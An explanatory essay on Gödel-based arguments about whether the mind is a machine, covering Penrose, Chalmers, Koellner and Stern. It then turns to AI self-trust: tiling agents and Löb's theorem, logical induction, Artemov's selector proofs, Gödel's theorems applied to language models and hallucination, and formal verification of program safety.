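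This definition is much stricter than ordinary calibration because it has to hold for every program separately. Weather forecasters are calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain, even if they are badly wrong about a particular day. Similarly, a system could be wrong about this program and still be calibrated in the ordinary sense.

### Knowing that one is a machine

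To find out whether some cleverer argument could prove the first half of Gödel's disjunction, logicians have written down axioms for absolute provability. The system that Koellner uses is epistemic arithmetic with truth (EAT). It adds to PA a symbol K, where K(A) means that A is absolutely provable, with these axioms:

1. K(A), if A is a truth of logic.
2. If K(A → B) and K(A), then K(B).
3. If K(A), then A.
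4. If K(A), then K(K(A)).

EAT also has the usual axioms for truth, but its truth predicate applies only to sentences that don't contain it, which prevents the liar paradox. All of EAT's axioms are absolutely provable, so the idealized mind knows, for instance, each instance of axiom 3.

This mind knows every truth of logic, even though most of them have more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Koellner grants the mind this much power because the more it can do, the easier it should be to show that no machine can match it.

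William Reinhardt showed that EAT proves Gödel's disjunction. He also distinguished three versions of mechanism. Let F₁, F₂, F₃ and so on be a list of all formal theories, each corresponding to a machine.

| Thesis | In symbols | Consistent with EAT? |
|---|---|---|
| Some machine matches the mind | ∃e (K = Fₑ) | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| The mind knows that some machine matches it | K ∃e (K = Fₑ) | Yes (Carlson, 2000) |
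| There is a particular machine that the mind knows to match it | ∃e K(K = Fₑ) | No (Reinhardt) |

The last thesis fails because it leads to a contradiction. Suppose the mind knows that it matches F₁₇. It also knows that whatever it can prove is true, so it knows that F₁₇ is sound. By the conditional claim, it can then prove something that F₁₇ cannot, so it does not match F₁₇. This reasoning doesn't work for a mind that knows that *some* machine matches it but not which one. Similarly, you can know that one ticket in a lottery will win without knowing which one.

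Lucas and Penrose wanted to refute the thesis that some machine matches the mind, which is the negation of the first half of Gödel's disjunction. (Koellner's 2018 text mistakenly calls it the first half, and its later recap swaps the numbers of the two Reinhardt theorems in the table.) The thesis's consistency with EAT does not make it true, but does mean that nobody can refute it from EAT's axioms alone, so an anti-mechanist needs a further premise about the mind, truth, or both. The consistency result also makes Benacerraf's objection precise.

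### Penrose's second argument

Penrose gave another argument near the end of chapter 3 of *Shadows of the Mind*, and most of the book's early critics overlooked it. Penrose's first argument needed us to look at a theory and see that it is sound. The second avoids this by starting from the supposition that the theory is us. Penrose (1996) restated it in a reply to critics, and it goes roughly as follows:

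1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that F captures every method of mathematical proof available to humans.
2. My methods are sound, so F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "I am F". On our supposition this axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
4. The Gödel sentence G(F′) is therefore true, and F′ does not prove it.
5. But I have just worked out that if I am F, then G(F′) is true. F captures everything that I can work out, so F proves this conditional. F′ has "I am F" as an axiom, so F′ proves G(F′).
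6. Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other theory.

Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, thought this argument much better than the earlier ones. He read step 1 as "I *know* that I am F", in which case the conclusion is only that I can't know which theory I am, as in the last row of the table. Penrose replied that merely supposing "I am F" is enough, and that the argument therefore rules out being F at all.

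Chalmers's main objection was to step 2, which relies on my knowing that my own methods are sound. With help from Daryl McCullough, he showed that even unshakable belief in one's own *consistency* leads to a contradiction, whether or not one is a machine. Let B(A) mean "I believe A", and suppose a reasoner who knows basic arithmetic meets these conditions:

- If it can assert A, it can assert B(A).
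- It asserts that it believes whatever follows by modus ponens from things it believes.
- It asserts that if it believes A, then it believes that it believes A.
- It asserts that it does not believe a contradiction.

Gödel's diagonal construction gives a sentence D that is provably equivalent to "I do not believe D". The reasoner can argue as follows. "Suppose I believe D. Then I believe that I believe D. But D is equivalent to my not believing it, so I also believe that I do not believe D. I would then believe a contradiction, and I don't believe any contradictions. So I do not believe D, and therefore D is true." The reasoner has now asserted D, so it can also assert that it believes D, which it has just shown would mean believing a contradiction.

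This is the second incompleteness theorem with belief in place of provability, and it doesn't require the beliefs to be the output of a program. Self-trust and the other conditions produce a contradiction on their own, so the contradiction in Penrose's argument is not good evidence against mechanism. Chalmers concluded that we may well be sound but can't know it with complete certainty.

In *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, Schwarz gives an even shorter paradox about knowledge. Let D now be equivalent to "I do not know D". If I knew D, it would be true, and so I would not know it. So I do not know D, and D is therefore true. I have proved D from premises I seem to know, yet I cannot know it. Schwarz takes this as a sign that our ordinary concept of mathematical knowledge is subtly inconsistent, and therefore too unreliable to support an argument against mechanism.

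EAT avoids these paradoxes because its K attaches directly to a sentence, like the word "not". The diagonal construction needs a predicate of the sentence's code number, such as B.

In the 1996 reply, Penrose agreed that a reasoner who trusts itself about every kind of statement falls into contradiction. He proposed restricting its assertions to statements that a particular computation never halts, and imagined a reasoner that asserts such a statement exactly when it is true. No machine could do this, so the reasoner is not a machine. The sentence D is about what the reasoner believes, so it is not a permitted statement. The reasoner can consistently think of itself as sound, as long as it makes official assertions only about computations.

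So self-trust need not be contradictory, but the remedy causes problems for the argument. Step 5 requires F to prove "if I am F, then G(F′) is true". G(F′) says that a certain computation never halts, but "I am F" is a statement about everything I can prove. Stern points out in *Penrose’s New Argument and Paradox* that if we restrict the rules for absolute provability to sentences of arithmetic, neither this step nor the move from F to F′ is still valid.

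### Attempts to repair the argument

Gödel had expected a proof that the mind is not a machine once someone solved the paradoxes of self-reference, so logicians looked for a theory of truth in which Penrose's reasoning would work. Shapiro (2003), in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument*, found that the argument appears to use "true" and "knowable" without restriction, which makes its premises inconsistent. The usual restrictions either make the reasoning invalid or require assumptions that a mechanist can reject.

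Koellner (2018) used a system called DTK in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*. In DTK, truth and absolute provability can apply to sentences about themselves. DTK proves Gödel's disjunction, but Penrose's argument is invalid in it, and it neither proves nor refutes either half of the disjunction. Stronger axioms for absolute provability do not change this. Corradini and Galvan (2022) replied in *Analysis of Penrose’s Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* that the two steps Koellner rejects become legitimate if one interprets their formulas as arithmetical, but they still found the argument partly inconclusive.

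Another theory might do better than DTK, so Stern asked what any theory would need for Penrose's steps to work. The claim that F′ is sound, for example, requires three rules: that "A is true" follows from A, that modus ponens preserves truth, and that "A is true" is equivalent to A when A is a sentence of arithmetic. Together, these rules are inconsistent. Restricting the first to sentences that don't contain the word "true" doesn't help, because the rules for absolute provability bring the contradiction back.

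One can, however, refute mechanism by a different route in a theory of truth called KF. *Proving that the Mind is Not a Machine?* (Stern 2018) combines KF with the principle that whatever is absolutely provable is true. Let L be the liar sentence, "L is not true". Every theory that uses ordinary logic proves "L or not L". If the mind matched such a theory, "L or not L" would be absolutely provable, and therefore true. In KF, a true "or" statement has at least one true side, but here the truth of either side leads to a contradiction. So the mind does not match any theory that uses ordinary logic.

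The proof is valid, but it distinguishes the mind from the machine by showing that the mind proves less, which is not what Lucas and Penrose wanted. In KF, "L or not L" is not true, so by the principle about absolute provability the mind can't prove it, although all of these theories can. KF also proves that ordinary logic has untrue theorems, and it cannot prove that its own conclusion about the mind is true. Stern thinks the argument exploits a defect of KF, and suggests that opponents of mechanism may need an argument that doesn't rely on Gödel's theorems.

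## Self-trust, verification and language models

Chalmers used sentence D to show that a reasoner who is completely certain of its own consistency contradicts itself. This is a problem for anyone designing an AI system that has to decide whether a newer version of itself should take over. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley worked on that problem at workshops in 2012 and 2013.

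### An agent that acts only on proof

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, modeled agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like tiles repeating across a floor. A simplified version shows the difficulty. Agent A uses a formal theory T that can describe the agent's surroundings as well as numbers. It performs an action b only after finding a proof in T of Safe(b), the sentence "b does no harm". A is considering whether to build a successor, B, that follows the same rule with the same theory but runs faster. Building B is an action too, so A first needs a proof that nothing B does will cause harm. A has B's code and can reason as follows:

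1. If B performs b, then T proves Safe(b), because B acts only on proofs.
2. If T proves Safe(b), then b is safe.
3. Therefore, if B performs b, then b is safe.

Step 1 follows from B's code. Step 2 is the sentence Prov(⌜Safe(b)⌝) → Safe(b), and by Löb's theorem T proves it only if T also proves Safe(b). So A can't rely on B's judgment in general. For each action B might take, A has to establish in advance either that the action is safe or that B won't take it. But B is worth building only if it can handle situations A did not foresee.

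The designers could add step 2 to T as an axiom for every b. If the axiom covers the enlarged theory itself, then by Löb's theorem that theory proves that every action is safe, including draining the coolant from a running reactor. If the axiom covers only the original T, this problem doesn't arise, and an A that uses the enlarged theory can approve a B that uses T. But B can then approve only a successor whose theory is weaker still. Each generation can prove less than the one before, even though a machine that improves itself should be getting better at mathematics.

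Parametric polymorphism, a repair from the same research group, keeps the theory fixed and weakens what an agent has to prove. The theory gets a new symbol κ for an unspecified whole number, and an agent has to prove only that its action leads to no harm for the next κ steps. New axioms allow a discounted form of trust, under which if κ is above 0 and the theory proves some statement about κ, the statement holds for κ − 1. Suppose B acts one step after A. A can argue that B's action is harmless for κ − 1 steps, and the harmless step of building B brings the total to κ. Löb's theorem does not block this argument, because the theory never proves that κ is above 0. However, the method suits only goals of this step-by-step kind. If the goal is that a bridge eventually gets built, which doesn't involve κ, A would have to prove that κ is above 0 before it could trust B, and it can't.

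Löb's theorem can also help agents. *Math for AI safety* (Levine 2026) describes FairBot, a program that plays one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it finds a proof in PA that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. Let S be the sentence "both cooperate". If PA proves S, each program finds the proof and cooperates, and PA can verify this from the code. So PA proves "if PA proves S, then S", and by Löb's theorem it proves S. Researchers have since checked such arguments in Lean. The argument works because finding a proof of S causes the programs to do what S describes, whereas finding a proof that draining the coolant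 is safe has no effect on the reactor.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

No current AI system acts only on proof, and neither do engineers, who replace one control program with another based on tests. An agent may only need to think its successor is very likely to be right. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

In the same year Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way to assign probabilities to statements about those same probabilities. MIRI announced the result in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013). A language can't define its own truth predicate, but it can contain a symbol for a function P that assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences about P. The four researchers required P to be coherent, meaning that it obeys the laws of probability and logic. They also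 required that, for any sentence S, whenever P(S) lies strictly between two fractions a and b, P assigns probability 1 to the sentence "P(S) lies strictly between a and b".

Let H be the sentence "P(H) is less than 0.3". If P(H) were below 0.3, P would have to assign probability 1 to that fact, so P(H) would be 1. If P(H) were above 0.3, P would have to assign probability 1 to that fact, so P(H) would be 0. Both are contradictions, so P(H) is exactly 0.3. P then assigns probability 1 to P(H) being between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but only 0.3 to P(H) being below 0.3, and this small uncertainty about the exact value of P(H) prevents the paradox.

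A graph of the probability that H ought to have against the probability p that it does have shows why such a P exists. The graph is at 1 while p is below 0.3 and drops to 0 after that, so it jumps over the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal. But at 0.3 itself, P may leave it uncertain whether p is below 0.3, so every value from 0 to 1 is acceptable there. These values fill the jump with a vertical line that crosses the diagonal at 0.3. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees a crossing of this kind for all sentences at once, but it gives no method for finding one.

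*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky's post about the result, said that the obstacle would remain until someone had a computable version and a worked example of a self-modifying agent. P meets the condition about describing itself, but *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that P must assign probability zero to the claim that P is coherent and meets a version of that condition. This is similar to the limit that the second incompleteness theorem places on provability.

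A related device is the reflective oracle, a hypothetical source of answers about how programs that consult it will probably behave. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) considers a program that asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs the opposite of the answer. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and neither answer is wrong. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses such oracles to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. "Limit-computable" means that a program can approach the answers by revising its guesses, as it can for the halting problem.

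*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, describes a reasoner that can be programmed. It treats probabilities as prices. As Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues explain in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents is a probability of 50%. Each day a slow proof search produces more theorems, and the prices change. The prices form a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy that risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profit from them. For example, if shares in statements that some very remote digit of π is a 7 stayed at 20 cents, a trader could keep selling them and make unlimited profit, so the prices settle near 10 cents until a calculation gives the answer.

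Suppose the theory is PA and PA is consistent. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches $1. A program that presumed every theory consistent until someone refuted it would do as well on these sentences, but a logical inductor also learns to reject inconsistent theories, often long before it could find the contradiction. The price of Con(PA), which covers proofs of every length, never approaches $0 or $1.

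The reasoner trusts its own later prices. Supposing that it will price S above 90 cents at some later date, it now gives S a probability of at least about 90%. Critch (2016), a co-author, summarized this as assigning high probability to its own predictions being accurate. This is a probabilistic version of step 2 and the closest thing so far to what agent A needed. However, the guarantees hold only in the long run, with no bound on how long that is, and the algorithm is much too slow to use.

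*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) returns to tiling with agents that maximize expected utility instead of searching for proofs. In its simplest result, an agent chooses its response to every possible observation in a single decision. If outcomes depend only on behavior, this agent gains nothing by rewriting itself, since it could have chosen the same behavior directly. But it also makes no later decisions that it would need to trust. The results for an agent that decides case by case require much stronger assumptions. For example, a self-modification can change only one future response, and the agent must already know exactly how good its best future choice will be, or overestimate it. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They hope to replace such assumptions with a form of logical induction,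 but on any given day a logical inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences, and a full description of its later beliefs is too long to be among them.

### A consistency proof inside PA

Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, argues that the obstacle to self-verification is less general than people think. In a 2025 article and a 2026 survey, *Provability of Consistency*, he replaces the single sentence Con(PA) with an infinite series of sentences of the form "n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1", one for each number n. A selector proof of the series consists of a program that turns any n into a PA proof of the nth sentence, and a single PA proof that the program always succeeds.

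Artemov's program handles one derivation at a time. PA cannot define truth for all arithmetical sentences, but it can define truth for sentences up to any fixed level of complexity. Given a derivation, the program finds a level that covers all its lines and uses the truth definition for that level to show, line by line, that the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth. Since 0 = 1 is not true, the derivation does not end in 0 = 1. Artemov concludes that PA can certify its own consistency in the sense Hilbert intended, and that this removes a supposed barrier to self-verifying AI.

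Artemov accepts Gödel's theorem, and Con(PA) is still unprovable in PA. PA proves that every sentence in the series has a proof in PA. To conclude that they are all true, it would need the principle that whatever PA proves is true, and by Löb's theorem PA cannot prove that principle.

A much simpler program also passes the formal test. Given n, it checks whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1. If n doesn't, the program writes out the calculation as a proof of that fact. If n does, PA is inconsistent, and the program derives the required sentence from the contradiction. PA proves that this always works, yet the program gives us no reason to think PA is consistent. Artemov excludes such contrived selectors by requiring a sound informal argument behind the formal one. He admits that this takes an informal judgment, but replies that the orthodox view needs the same kind of judgment to exclude Rosser's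 contrived definition of consistency. The reply is fair, but it means that our confidence in PA comes from the informal argument, and the formal certificate shows only that this argument used nothing beyond PA.

Artemov also thinks Con(PA) is too strong, because "for all x" in PA covers the nonstandard numbers that exist in unintended models of the axioms. One can answer that Con(PA), read as a statement about ordinary whole numbers, is true exactly when PA is consistent.

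If B sends agent A a particular proof of Safe(b), A can check it and then has its own proof that b is safe. A can even prove in advance that this will work for every proof B might send, which amounts to a selector proof of step 2. But this shows only that T will *prove* each of B's actions safe, and A needs to know that each action will *be* safe. So A can supervise B by checking every proof before B acts, but it can't approve B once and for all. Selector proofs don't help with a stronger successor either. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA), or of any stronger theory.

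### Does the theorem apply to language models?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and picks one at random. Unless the software cuts off the unlikely tokens, every sentence has some chance of appearing, and so does its negation. The set of everything the model might write is therefore inconsistent, and Gödel's theorem does not restrict it.

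We can remove the randomness by always taking the most likely token, then ask the model whether each arithmetical sentence is true, allowing "don't know" as an answer. If the model always gives an answer, a program can decide which sentences it calls true. No program can decide which sentences are theorems of a consistent theory that contains Q. So if the model accepts the axioms of Q, it must either contradict itself or miss some consequence of what it accepts, and people do both. A model can also reason in PA in one conversation and in ZFC in the next, or accept a new axiom from a user. Gödel's theorem applies to such changes only if a fixed program makes them all without outside input.

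Gödel's theorem applies more directly to a language model whose proofs must pass Lean's checks, because the results Lean accepts all belong to one formal theory. If that theory is consistent, the combined system will never prove the theory's Gödel sentence. It can still prove important results. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, together with a version in Lean. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians did not settle the three-dimensional case until 2025.

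Other arguments concern hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods fluently. Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli argued in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) that no training can remove it. They define hallucination as any difference between a model's output and a computable "ground truth" function, and use a diagonal construction to find a function that every model on a given list gets wrong. For a single model, the function can simply define the correct answer to each question as the model's answer with one extra word. The proof is valid, but it shows only that no model matches every computable function. It doesn't show that a model must be wrong about the capital of France. The paper's definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the function gives some other answer.

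Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, describes a 2024 argument in which Banerjee and colleagues appeal directly to Gödel to claim that a model can't verify its answers because its training data are incomplete. The theorem doesn't support this argument, because an incomplete theory is one that leaves a sentence undecided, which is different from a dataset that is missing facts. Karpowicz's own impossibility result comes from economic theory about combining reports from competing sources. According to this result, under certain conditions a model's answer carries more confidence than its components justify, though the answer may still be true. Karpowicz compares this result to Gödel's theorem only as a speculative analogy.

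Statistics explains everyday hallucination better than Gödel's theorem does. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in 2024 that if a model's probabilities are well calibrated, its hallucination rate must be at least roughly the fraction of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. Someone's birthday, mentioned on a single web page, is a typical example of such a fact, and it is not undecidable.

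### Proving that a program is safe

No program can decide for every program whether it will misbehave. This holds for any precise definition of misbehavior that some programs meet and others don't. A similar argument concludes from this that nobody can prove an AI system safe, but that doesn't follow, because individual programs can still be verified. For example, it is easy to verify by induction that a program that counts down from n to 0 stops. The impossibility proofs rely on programs built to defeat the verifier, such as Panigrahy and Sharan's program that consults a verifier and does the opposite. An engineer can refuse to run any program that comes without a proof.

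Until recently the main difficulty was labor. Verifying the core of the seL4 operating system took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that, in a project with the company Theorem, Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first fixed bugs it had found in the code.

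These proofs establish exactly what their statements specify. One result in Anthropic's report shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not establish whether the programs compute the right answer, what happens with longer inputs, or whether the chip works as its designers intended. Levine warns of a related failure, in which a tool correctly proves a weaker statement than its user had in mind.

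For AI systems this gap is much wider. The story of A and B depends on having a sentence Safe(b) that means "b does no harm", and nobody knows how to write that sentence for a language model used by millions of people. Even a good specification depends on assumptions about the world. Levine imagines a pizza delivery drone with a harmless goal but a map that marks a highway as the customer's address. A proof that the drone always lands at the marked address would be correct, but the drone would still land on the highway.
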